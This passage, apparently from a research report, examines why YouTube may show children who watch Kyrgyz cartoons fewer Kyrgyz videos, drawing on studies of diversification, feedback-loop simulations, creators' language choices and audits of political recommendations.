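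These results suggest how a child could be shown fewer Kyrgyz videos even without a rule against Kyrgyz, though none of them concerns language. Suppose the system tests whether a child who watches fairy tales in Kyrgyz also likes toy trains. If most toy-train videos are in Russian or English or have no words, the videos it tries will usually not be in Kyrgyz. A child who watches fairy tales in Russian could be shown toy-train videos in Russian.

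### Variety on purpose

A platform may also add variety because viewers get bored. YouTube (2019) described complaints about too many similar recommendations, such as a stream of cookie videos after a viewer watched one snickerdoodle recipe. The company responded by recommending videos from a wider set of topics. A child who has watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons may look similar to the cookie viewer in the recommender's data, although the parents in Bishkek would have been happy for every recommendation to be in Kyrgyz.

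The announcement was about topics, and YouTube could vary those while still suggesting videos in one language. More variety in videos also doesn't guarantee more variety in who made them. In the suggestions that Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues collected the following year, the videos changed over time, but some channels kept appearing.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more precise method, tested on YouTube. It works after ranking, when the system arranges the final page. The system estimates what the viewer is in the mood for and fills the first place. It then assumes that the viewer didn't want that video, lowers its estimate that the viewer is in that mood, and fills the next place. In the paper's example, after placing one yoga video, the system is less likely to place another, though it still can.

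An invented example using Bayes' rule gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that a child wants Kyrgyz cartoons and a 40% chance that the child wants something else. The child has a 50% chance of enjoying any given video of the kind they want, and the Kyrgyz cartoons have slightly higher ranking scores. Ranking by score alone would fill all six places with Kyrgyz cartoons.

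After placing one Kyrgyz cartoon, the system assumes the child rejects it and lowers its estimate for Kyrgyz from 60% to 43%, so it puts something else second. It then assumes the child rejects that too, which brings the estimate back to 60%, and it puts a Kyrgyz cartoon third. The page ends up with three Kyrgyz videos out of six. With a starting estimate of 90%, it would have had five.

Diversification of this kind therefore removes little of a category when the system's estimate of the viewer's interest in it is high. The audit's puppets ended with about one Kyrgyz video in six. In this example, diversification would produce that share only if the system's starting estimate for Kyrgyz were about 10% or lower, so something else would already have caused most of the reduction.

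YouTube has a good reason to keep such a method, because Wang and colleagues found in live tests that it increased both the number of people using YouTube each day and their overall enjoyment. One of the moods they describe is a wish to explore. A video satisfies that wish if the viewer has never engaged with its creator, as with a Kyrgyz cartoon from an unfamiliar channel.

### How much of a feed follows known interests?

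Experiments inside a platform measure what happens when engineers change the amount of exploration. TikTok is the best source for estimating how much there already is, since its users can request their own records under European data-protection law. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of 220 users who had donated their records.

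The researchers counted a video as following a known interest if it passed any of seven tests. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked, or come from the creator of a recent video the user had watched to the end. A little over half of the videos passed. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% passed by chance. They concluded that TikTok was following known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

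The method labels a video as exploration whenever it fails all seven tests, but TikTok was not necessarily experimenting with every such video. Some could be hits that everyone gets, or videos on a favourite subject with unusual hashtags. A feed could also stay in one language even if half of its videos failed the tests.

The share that followed known interests was fairly stable after the first hundred videos. If YouTube explores in a similar way, a child's Kyrgyz recommendations should level off below 100% rather than keep falling. Eight browsing steps are too few to tell whether the puppets' recommendations were about to level off.

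In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits with accounts that each watched 1,000 videos over four sessions. After likes and follows, TikTok first recommended a wider range of videos (exploration), then concentrated heavily on those matching the account's apparent interests (exploitation). If YouTube follows a similar pattern, the drop in Kyrgyz videos would be temporary, which is another reason to run puppet accounts for longer.

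That finding is shaky, though. Records the team requested from TikTok suggested that the platform had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Changing how the team measured personalisation could also reverse a conclusion. The team found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, whereas Vombatkere and colleagues had ranked liking and following first.

### Too little exploration or too much?

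If YouTube explores too little, it may underestimate Kyrgyz cartoons because few children have had the chance to watch them. A child who has watched ten should then see few more, from the first screen onward. Those that appear should mostly be well-known titles, and they should soon repeat. Russian cartoons and popular Kyrgyz songs would not be affected, since YouTube has plenty of data on both.

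If the problem is too much exploration or deliberate variety, YouTube has detected the child's interest but still uses some recommendations for other topics. The first screen could be mostly Kyrgyz videos, with unfamiliar topics mixed in as the session goes on. If the child ignores these and keeps choosing Kyrgyz videos, the Kyrgyz share should hold steady or recover. Viewers with other interests should also see new topics.

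The audit's results don't fully fit either account. Kyrgyz was ahead of every other label on the first screen, which is hard to explain if YouTube was badly underestimating Kyrgyz cartoons. But the Russian-child and Kyrgyz-adult puppets kept getting mainly the language they had watched, so a general push for variety can't fully explain the results either. The two could work together if YouTube offers every child new topics but has hardly tested the Kyrgyz videos on those topics. The puppets' random clicks remain a simpler explanation for at least some of the fall.

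An outside team could learn a lot by changing how the puppets click. After the same ten cartoons, half the puppets would pick a Kyrgyz video whenever one appeared, and the other half would pick at random, for several hundred more videos. If the first group's Kyrgyz share stayed low and the same few titles kept coming back, too little exploration would be the better explanation. If the share held up or recovered, YouTube had probably already recognised the interest, and either deliberate variety or random clicking had diluted its effect on the recommendations. Counting topics as well as languages would help to tell variety from random clicking, because deliberate variety should bring new topics even to the first group.

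YouTube could run a cleaner test with two random groups of children. It would switch off the diversification step for one group. For the other, it would guarantee every Kyrgyz cartoon its first thousand showings, splitting the catalogue as Su and colleagues did. A higher Kyrgyz share in the first group would suggest that the diversification step had been adding too much variety. If Kyrgyz cartoons were still being recommended to the second group after the guaranteed showings ran out, YouTube had been underestimating their appeal.

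## How can feedback loops shrink a small category over time?

Every video a child plays becomes data for later recommendations, so a category's small disadvantage can grow. Within minutes, each click changes the next list of videos (the session loop). Over days or months, the platform retrains its models on viewing that its own recommendations helped to cause (the system loop). Over years, creators may move to the language that gets more views, which leaves fewer videos to recommend in the less-watched language (the supply loop). In their audit, Escher and colleagues could observe only the session loop.

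### Within a session

In the audit, the puppets' random picks drove the feedback loop within each session. Each video they picked in another language lowered the share of Kyrgyz videos in their history, so the next list could contain fewer Kyrgyz videos, which would make another non-Kyrgyz pick more likely.

A constant rate of decline fits the audit's result well. If each step multiplies the odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation by 0.85, the seven steps from the first list to the eighth multiply them by 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, compared with 0.33 in the audit. Starting at 35%, the Kyrgyz share would fall to 31%, 28%, 25%, 22%, 19%, 17% and then 15%.

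The figure of 0.85 was chosen to fit the fall and does not explain why it happened. Given the audit's confidence interval, the figure could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.91. The odds ratio of 0.33 compares only the first and last steps, so it would be the same whether the decline was steady or came in one large drop after the first click.

A simple invented rule shows how heavily new clicks would have to count for the loop to cause a fall this large. Suppose the Kyrgyz share of recommendations is always 35% of the Kyrgyz share of the viewing history, and the puppet picks a video at random at every step. If every video in the history counts equally, the Kyrgyz share falls only to about 25% by the eighth list. For it to fall to 15%, each new click would have to count as much as four of the original ten cartoons. That weighting is plausible in the sidebar, where the video now playing is the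 main signal, but less plausible on the homepage.

Under the same rule, a child who always picked Kyrgyz videos would stay at 35%, and a child who never did would drop to about 9%. The loop therefore has no built-in direction, and its outcome depends a good deal on the child's choices.

### When a model trains on its own recommendations

In the system loop, the platform logs what everyone watches and uses that log to train the next version of the model. The log doesn't record what people would have watched if they had been shown a different list.

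Suppose a log contains 1,000 views, 100 of them of Kyrgyz videos, but only 8% of the model's recommendations are Kyrgyz. If the next 100 views follow those recommendations, 8 will be Kyrgyz, and the Kyrgyz share of the log will fall from 10% to 9.8% (108 of 1,100 views). The share falls faster if engineers discard old data. If they train only on the latest 100 views, and the model always recommends Kyrgyz videos at four-fifths of their share in the data, the share falls from 10% to 8%, then 6.4%, and reaches 3.3% after five rounds.

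Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a general formula for popularity. If a dataset has D ratings and K new ones come from recommendations, the average popularity of the items in the data rises by

Kθ / (D + K)

where θ is how much more popular the recommended items are than those already in the data. They conclude that popularity must rise every round, but this follows only if θ stays above zero. A recommender that matched the mix in its data would have no bias for the loop to amplify.

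Mansoury and colleagues also ran a simulation on the MovieLens film ratings. In each of 20 rounds, every simulated user accepted a film from the recommendations, and the researchers retrained the model. With all three algorithms they tested, the recommendations shifted toward more popular films and covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their starting point than men's did, toward the average for all users. The researchers point out that only the record of people's tastes had changed. In the same way, if a child picks a Russian cartoon because the list offers nothing in Kyrgyz, the choice appears in the log as a preference for Russian cartoons.

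How often a recommender is retrained strongly affects how alike its users' choices become. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with what perfect recommendations would have produced. When they trained each algorithm only once, the overlap rose slightly above that level, but the difference then faded. When they retrained after every round, the difference kept growing, with no matching benefit to users. The users served worst by the recommendations had generally become the most like their nearest neighbours. YouTube's models are much closer to the second case, because they keep training on new views.

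### A hundred rounds of music

The simulation closest to the Kyrgyz case is about music. In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used LFM-2b, a collection of listening records from Last.fm. Their sample covered 11,776 users and about 100,000 tracks from 2018 and 2019, and they labelled each track with the artist's country. American artists had 45% of the plays, although American users accounted for only 14%. On average, 18% of a user's listening was local, meaning the artist came from the user's own country.

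In each of 100 rounds, the team trained a model and had it recommend ten tracks to each simulated user that the user had not yet played. The user then played one of the ten, with about a 15% chance of playing the top track and about a 6% chance of playing the tenth. The team added these plays to the training data for the next round. By the end, about a third of the average user's history was simulated.

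They repeated this with six models:

- Pop recommends the most-played tracks to everyone and serves as a baseline.
- ItemKNN finds tracks that share listeners, much like YouTube's 2010 method.
- BPR is a form of matrix factorisation.
- NeuMF adds a neural network to matrix factorisation.
- MultiVAE compresses a user's history and predicts what else belongs in it.
- LightGCN passes information along the network that links users to tracks.

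The table compares the results after 100 rounds with the users' original histories. The changes are relative, so NeuMF's 39.7% fall would reduce a local share of 18% to about 11%. The last column shows how far each user's mix of local, American and other music had shifted, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Change in local share of recommendations | Change in local share of histories | Shift in users' country mix |
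|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | −47.5% | −22.5% | 0.128 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | −19.5% | 0.096 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | −10.5% | 0.092 |
| BPR | −6.6% | −7.0% | 0.083 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | −3.6% | 0.077 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +2.1% | 0.124 |

The falls for Pop, NeuMF, MultiVAE and BPR were statistically significant. These averages include American users, for whom local music is American music. Outside the United States and Britain, NeuMF cut the local share of listening histories by 23% to 67%, depending on the country.

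The loop caused only part of this, because in the first round every model except LightGCN already recommended a different share of local music from the share in the data. Over the following rounds, NeuMF and MultiVAE moved further from the data's share, while ItemKNN and BPR appeared to drift back toward it. The same loop can therefore widen or narrow an initial bias, depending on the model.

ItemKNN kept users' mix of popular and obscure tracks closest to the original, yet it shifted their country mix more than any other model except Pop. Lesota and colleagues report this mismatch without explaining it. Part of the reason may be that a model can replace an obscure Finnish track with an equally obscure Swedish one, which changes the country mix but not the popularity mix.

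The average local share can also hide large changes. If one listener gets only local music and another gets none, the average may not move, although both have lost their own mix. ItemKNN's local share rose in some countries and fell in others, which would help explain why its overall change was small. A platform that checked popularity bias, or even the total share of Kyrgyz views, could therefore miss the viewers whose recommendations had changed the most.

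The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that users from less represented countries, such as Finland, suffer most in the long run. Finnish users' country mix shifted more than the average user's with all six models. But the local share of their histories fell significantly only with NeuMF (by 35%) and Pop (by 53%). It hardly changed with LightGCN and rose by 16% with ItemKNN, though that rise was not significant. NeuMF also reduced the share of local music more for Japanese, Italian, Russian and Polish users than for Finns.

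The number of users also doesn't explain which countries did worst. Brazilians' country mix shifted less than Finns', and the team suggest this is because the data had 1,064 Brazilian users and only 420 Finnish ones. But Poland and Russia had about as many users as Brazil, and their users' mix shifted more than the Brazilians' with every model.

In many countries, local music's share fell without a significant rise in American music. The team infer that tracks from other countries gradually replaced local music, and that it declined because its share was low to begin with, rather than because of competition from one dominant country. The Kyrgyz result was similar, in that English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz ones although parents were worried about Russian.

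Country is a rough stand-in for language, since a Finnish band that sings in English counts as local. Users in the simulation could also never play the same track twice, whereas children in Bishkek often rewatched videos. Repeat viewing could protect a favourite Kyrgyz cartoon or make a Russian hit even more dominant.

### What simulated users accept

These results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose. In the music simulation, each listener played one recommended track every round and chose it based only on its position in the list. A Finnish user offered nine American tracks and one Finnish track did not favour the Finnish one. The audit's puppets picked videos in a similar way. This way of choosing probably makes the loop look stronger than it would be among people who seek out their own language.

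Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users preferences, but an item's position on the list also strongly affected their choices. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it was more than six times as appealing. Users also couldn't repeat an item or change their tastes.

In a newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recommenders using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. The simulation covered two years, with retraining every month. Users followed the recommendations 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the time. The rest of the time, they chose from a mixture of popular items, their own past choices and a few unfamiliar items.

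On the Amazon data, purchases became more concentrated as people relied more on recommendations. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration and is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all sales. With one model, SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. For example, with the same model, coffee purchases were 36% higher when users followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. The effect was much weaker for music, where another model, ItemKNN, brought little-known artists new listeners.

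A small category can lose viewers even as each person watches a wider variety of videos. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that recommendations broadened what each shopper bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Similarly, children might each watch a wider range of cartoons while Kyrgyz cartoons lose viewers overall.

Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the broadening is misleading. At the end of their simulation, users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied histories than those who relied on them less, but variety had fallen over time in every group. It fell even in the group that ignored recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated users' habit of returning to popular items and past favourites probably accounts for some of the decline.

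### When the loop settles or reverses

Concentration grew more slowly over time in both of Barlacchi and colleagues' datasets, which suggests it was approaching a limit. A simple model of Kyrgyz viewing shows why a feedback loop can stop before a category disappears.

Suppose a fraction *a* of views comes from recommendations, and the recommender gives Kyrgyz *b* times its share of the latest views. The remaining views come from people's own searches, of which a fraction *c* is for Kyrgyz videos. If the engineers train each new model only on the latest views, the Kyrgyz share settles at

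(1 − a)c / (1 − ab)

If 70% of views come from recommendations, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 10%, the share settles at 6.8%. If 90% of views come from recommendations, it settles at 3.6%. The share falls to zero only if nobody looks for Kyrgyz videos independently. If *b* is 1.2, meaning that the recommender slightly favours Kyrgyz videos, the share in the first case settles at about 19%. Exploration could counteract the shrinkage by raising *b*.

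A feedback loop can also help a small category if its videos are good. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that rising popularity can bring a high-quality item to more people. A Kyrgyz cartoon that did well with its first few hundred children could benefit from the same process that holds others back. However, it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because of the system.

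Evidence from live platforms is mixed. In their review of online experiments, Barlacchi and colleagues cite some research in which recommendations led individuals to explore more but concentrated demand overall. Other work, including two studies of Spotify, found that recommendations made people's listening less diverse. Most such experiments observe people only briefly, which makes it hard to see where a feedback loop would settle.

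Recommendations do not always wear down local culture. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, notes that local artists remained predominant in Italy as streaming grew. This doesn't show that recommenders helped them, and Italian music has a much larger market than Kyrgyz cartoons. Still, the Italian case is a useful check on simulations, whose results can depend on the model used. In the results from Lesota and colleagues, the local share of Italian users' histories fell by 57% with NeuMF but rose by 49% with LightGCN, so testing only one model would have led to a confident prediction that the other contradicted.

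### Creators who change language

Feedback loops can also reduce the number of videos available to recommend. A creator who gets few views in a small language may switch to a larger one or give up. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which platforms promote creators whose work gets early engagement, and the promotion brings them more engagement. It adds that this rewards people who use bots to fake the early engagement.

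Catalan creators in Spain have for years had to choose between making videos in Catalan and in Spanish. *Català, youtubers i instagramers*, a University of Barcelona study (Massaguer Comes, Flors-Mas and Vila, 2021), describes a vicious circle. Young people watch mostly videos in Spanish, so Catalan creators make most of their videos in Spanish, and young people come to see Spanish as the normal language of the medium.

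In February 2020, the researchers compared popular channels by Catalan creators, ten working in Catalan and ten in Spanish. They excluded one of the Catalan-language creators from their main comparison because he worked mostly in Spanish. The remaining Catalan-language channels averaged about 31,000 subscribers, while the Spanish-language channels averaged 5 million. The Spanish-language channels also averaged 690 million total views, about 400 times the Catalan-language average of 1.7 million.

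Spanish has about 53 times as many speakers as Catalan, so its larger potential audience explains much of this gap. But the Spanish-language channels got about 103 times as many views per video, roughly twice what would be expected from the number of speakers. They had also posted almost four times as many videos, which the researchers take as a possible sign that their creators were more professional. Since the study picked channels that were already popular, a beginner can't use the figures to predict how many views a change of language would bring.

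Massaguer Comes and colleagues say that YouTube makes the initial inequality worse by giving more visibility to videos that already have views, though they did not test this themselves. They also doubt that money is the whole explanation, because creators often choose a language before they can realistically expect to earn from it. Joan Grivé, who became known for his Catalan videos, had assumed that being a YouTuber meant working in Spanish, and this put him off. Other creators worried about politics. When AuronPlay, a Catalan star who works in Spanish, tweeted a greeting in Catalan in 2014, some people took it as support for independence, which he denied.

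Not all of these pressures favoured Spanish. Grivé and other creators believed that working in Catalan had helped them succeed, because few others did and viewers felt that the videos were meant for them. Some also earned money outside YouTube, for example by working with Catalan media, so views mattered less to them. All five young people in the study's discussion groups said they would watch more Catalan videos if these matched their interests. That is a very small group, but their answers suggest that some of the demand existed before there were videos to meet it.

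Children's videos may do better than the averages suggest. The researchers left them out of the comparison because the study was about teenagers and young adults. But by far the most-followed creator in Catalan was Dàmaris Gelabert, who makes videos for children and had nearly two million subscribers. A small language with about 10 million speakers can evidently support a large children's channel.

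It is less clear whether the supply loop has started in Kyrgyzstan. Balastan and UNICEF don't depend on advertising the way an independent creator might, so they can keep posting cartoons even if YouTube rarely recommends them. But other creators made most of the Kyrgyz children's videos in the audit, and low viewing figures could discourage them.

The audit found little sign that Kyrgyz creators had switched to Russian. Ethnically Kyrgyz people spoke Russian in only 8.6% of the videos in which they appeared. This is weak evidence because the puppets recorded only videos that YouTube recommended or returned in searches. Creators who had switched to Russian and failed to find an audience would probably be missing from the data, as would those who had stopped making videos. A better test would be to count new Kyrgyz children's videos by year and ask creators who had stopped or changed language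 why they did.

### From the screen to speech

In the earlier model, people who searched for Kyrgyz videos kept the Kyrgyz share above zero. If watching Russian videos makes children less willing or able to use Kyrgyz, they will search for Kyrgyz videos less often, and that protection will weaken. Parents in Bishkek feared something similar.

The fieldworkers saw behaviour consistent with this fear. Children often sang and quoted from a Russian-language fan video about Wednesday, the character from the Addams Family. Escher and colleagues also report that the children's Russian sounded closer to Moscow Russian than their parents' did. In a village outside the capital, a government employee said her granddaughter could name the colours in English and Russian but not in Kyrgyz. She pointed to the girl's constant phone use, but also thought the girl would speak more Kyrgyz if her mother worked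 shorter hours.

In their discussion, Escher and colleagues go further and say that YouTube's recommendations shape how children speak, and that this causes language shift. The fieldwork doesn't measure this effect. If a child repeats a phrase from a video, that shows the child learned it there, but not that the child would otherwise have spoken more Kyrgyz. Children who already prefer Russian will also choose more Russian videos, so the influence could easily run in both directions.

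Separating the two would take an experiment with families. Researchers could randomly assign children to receive a regular supply of either Kyrgyz cartoons or an equal amount of Russian ones, and record how they spoke at home before and several months after. If the children given Kyrgyz cartoons began to use more Kyrgyz than the others, that would be evidence that viewing affects speech. If both groups watched what they were given and spoke much as before, the main causes would more likely lie in the children's homes, schools and friendships.

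## Do audits of other content find the same thing?

The Kyrgyz audit covers one platform, one small language and a few short playlists. Its result would look less like an accident of the playlists if other audits had also found that people who watch a category get less of it than newcomers do. Most comparable audits are about politics or conspiracy theories, where the usual worry is that YouTube recommends too much of what people have watched.

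The results of these audits can be misleading because drift is easy to mistake for the paradox. Drift is a fall in a category's share as a viewer keeps watching, whereas the paradox is a share lower than a new user would get. Suppose a puppet watches ten chess videos, and chess then falls from 60% of its recommendations to 20% within an hour. That is a large drift, but if chess makes up 1% of a new user's homepage, the puppet's share is still twenty times as high.

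The chess example also suggests that the paradox should be rare. A viewer's share can fall below the newcomer's only if newcomers get a fair amount of the category. In Bishkek, at least a quarter of the newcomer's homepage was in Kyrgyz, so a viewer's share could fall well below that. Few newcomers anywhere get much chess or many videos about a flat earth. An audit of such a subject would probably find no paradox even with an ideal comparison group, so we can learn little from it about Kyrgyz cartoons.

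### Interests that YouTube reinforced

The largest of these audits is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, published in December 2023. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets across five political positions, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 random videos from its own category for 30 seconds each.

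To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at who had tweeted about it. They counted the well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) that those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. For example, if the people sharing a video followed 30 left-wing figures and 10 right-wing ones, its slant would be −0.5, which falls in the "left" category.

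YouTube's homepage often recommended videos like those the partisan puppets had been trained on. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets, and a very-left video for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the matching shares were lower, at 48.0% and 33.6%. The puppets then followed successive "up next" suggestions, starting from one of their training videos. For right-leaning puppets, the share of matching videos grew with each successive suggestion they followed.

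Haroon and colleagues compared the homepages of partisan puppets with those of puppets trained on centrist videos, which, unlike newcomers, also had a watch history. Very-right videos took the top place for 24.1% of the centrist puppets and 65.5% of the very-right puppets. A newcomer's figure would have to be above 65.5%, which would be remarkably high, for the very-right puppets to be getting less than a newcomer.

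The centrist puppets are a more interesting parallel to the Kyrgyz child. After they watched 100 centrist videos, only 30.1% of their top recommendations were centrist, while 44.4% were right or very right. A comparison among trained puppets can't show whether a newcomer would have got more centrist videos than that or fewer.

A smaller experiment found that bots that watched conspiracy videos on YouTube were soon recommended a much larger share of them. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (2023), 20 bots signed in to accounts and watched 15 videos each. One group watched only ordinary videos, and the others chose conspiracy videos using different amounts of personalised input. After each video, the researchers recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations. When the bots that had watched conspiracy videos switched to ordinary ones, the change in their recommendations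 was much harder to undo than it had been to create.

If an interest can be that persistent, it is odd that the Kyrgyz-child puppets lost theirs within eight steps. A difference in method may partly explain this, because the conspiracy experiment recorded only homepages, while the Kyrgyz puppets also browsed the suggestions around individual videos. The conspiracy experiment also split only 20 bots between four viewing strategies, so each result rests on very few bots.

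The audit that comes closest to having a newcomer baseline covers Arabic videos that promote religious hatred. In *Deradicalizing YouTube*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022) first collected recommendations through YouTube's interface for outside programs, which ignores watch history. They then built watch histories over nine weeks for eight signed-in profiles, which differed in gender, Islamic denomination and whether their viewing was moderate or radical. The personalised recommendations contained 46% more hateful videos than the unpersonalised ones. A rise of that size would turn a share of 15% into about 22%.

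This is the opposite of the paradox, but the comparison is imprecise. Some of the eight profiles had watched moderate clerics, so the 46% combines profiles that had shown an interest in radical videos with profiles that had not. Comparing the two kinds of Shia profile avoids this problem, and the radical ones got 29% more hateful recommendations than the moderate ones. The unpersonalised figures also came from a programming interface, not from what a new user would see on screen. Albadi and colleagues rely on earlier research that found the two similar.

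On TikTok the evidence also points towards reinforcement. *TikTok mostró a los republicanos más contenido afín*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on a study in *Nature*, describes an audit during the 2024 American election. Accounts with a Republican profile received 11.5% more content matching their politics than Democratic accounts did. Both kinds of account had signalled an interest, so this difference can't show whether either received less matching content than a new account would. The earlier analysis of donated TikTok records had a more useful comparison, because the feeds it shuffled between users can stand in for an average user's recommendations. Users were shown more of what they liked than those shuffled feeds contained.

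### Interests that YouTube partly followed

Other audits found that YouTube devoted about half of its recommendations to a known interest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, set up three accounts for its study *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026). Each belonged to an imaginary American man of 29 or 30 with a single interest: cryptocurrency, the video game Minecraft or male stand-up comedians. For each account, analysts watched at least 150 videos on that interest in full, liked every one, and then played the whole list three times. A program then recorded the account's homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks.

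The list of key findings gives the share of recommendations related to each account's interest as 49% to 62%. The body of the report gives a range of 49% to 68%, with the gaming account highest. No account's share fell below 30% on any day.

Unlike the puppets in Bishkek, these accounts apparently watched nothing new during the two weeks. Even after an extremely strong signal, and without any random clicks, YouTube gave a third to a half of the recommendations to other subjects. But the mix then fluctuated instead of collapsing. ISD had no control account, though it hardly needed one for cryptocurrency, because a new user's homepage is very unlikely to have anything near 49% of its videos on that subject.

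An earlier ISD study, from 2022, had the kind of controls that the Kyrgyz audit needed. It trained accounts for Australian boys and young men on videos by right-wing figures, and ran two more accounts that watched only what YouTube recommended. Recommendations led all the accounts, including the two controls, towards the "manosphere", a loose network of creators hostile to feminism. Without the controls, the trained accounts' watch histories could easily have seemed to be the cause.

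*Spanish-Language News Consumers* (Gatewood, 2024), another ISD investigation, comes closer to the question of language. Two accounts, both for 35-year-old men in Florida, watched about an hour and a half of video over five days, most of it from Univision and other Spanish-language news channels. Their viewing differed on the fourth day, when one account watched a popular lifestyle vlogger and the other watched a channel that often shares conspiracy theories. A program then recorded both homepages every six hours for a month. Among the videos that appeared at least twice, 67% were related to what the first account had watched and 55% to what the second had.

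These figures don't show how much of the homepage was in Spanish, because the coders sorted videos by subject. They counted music as unrelated, for example, so a Spanish song would have lowered the score. The two accounts received 1,077 recommended videos, including those that both of them saw. Labelling these by language and adding a third account with no history would have repeated the Kyrgyz comparison on a small scale for a language with an enormous supply of videos.

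Because the two accounts watched different videos on the fourth day, each serves as a baseline for the other. Vloggers accounted for 31% of the repeated videos on the account that had watched a vlogger that day and 10% on the other. Conspiracy videos accounted for about 12% on the account that had watched them and none on the other. Each account therefore got more of what it had watched, but the increase was larger for vloggers in percentage points, even though each interest had taken up 21 minutes, a little over a fifth of the viewing time. Gatewood suggests that YouTube may hold conspiracy videos back. Vloggers may also be more popular, and with only one account of each kind, the difference between the two interests could be luck.

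### Interests that faded

Audits of Shorts have found the steepest drift. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, began with 4,542 Shorts, some about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, some about Taiwan's 2024 election and the rest from YouTube's general categories. They played each one in a fresh browser and scrolled through the next 50. They did this three times, watching each Short for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. For the two political sets, they then used a language model to rate each video's relevance to the topic from its title and transcript.

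Relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, however long the bot had watched. The topics shifted from politics to entertainment, and the recommended videos had far more views and likes than the starting ones. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compares still frames from the videos and captions generated from those frames, and reports a similar drift in topics.

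One Short is weak evidence of an interest, though, and YouTube may reasonably treat a browser that has played a single video about naval patrols almost as a new viewer. The bots that started from general videos got entertainment throughout, and their share of politics also fell, from about 10% to nearly zero. The political bots thus seem to have ended up with much the same feed as everyone else. Cakmak and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations moved away from the topic of one video, and nothing in their results suggests that watching politics left the bots with less of it than other viewers got.

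A second experiment by some of the same researchers let the bots express a preference as they scrolled. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) used 1,000 starting videos on each of four topics. In one condition, the bot skipped every Short after 3 seconds. In the other, a language model read each title, and the bot watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds depending on how relevant the title was. The researchers scored each video's relevance from 0 to 2 and added up the scores over 50 recommendations, so a feed that stayed on topic throughout would total about 100.

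| Topic | Bot skips everything | Bot stays for relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but even the best total is only about a sixth of the maximum.

Longer viewing made no difference in the first Shorts experiment but doubled relevance for broad topics in the second. The most likely reason is that the first set of bots watched every video for the same length of time, whether it was a dance clip or a video about the South China Sea, so their viewing time carried no information about what they preferred. In the second experiment, the bot stayed only for relevant videos, so YouTube could use the difference in viewing time to learn its preferences.

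The Kyrgyz puppets resembled the first set of bots because they picked videos at random. A child who lets Kyrgyz videos play and skips the others would be more like the second set.

The results for narrow topics are less encouraging. Bots that spent longer watching Shorts about the South China Sea were shown only slightly more of them. There may have been few such Shorts to recommend, or the bots may have seen them too rarely to show much of a preference. Either problem could also affect a child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons.

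### Separating the recommender from the viewer

None of these experiments shows what a real person with the same interest would have watched. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed this by copying real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories, each of 120 videos, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from a group that watched far-right news.

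For each history, four signed-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had no reason to treat them differently. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Any consistent difference after that point had to come from following YouTube's recommendations instead of the person's own choices.

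On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less-partisan videos than the bots that copied real people, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

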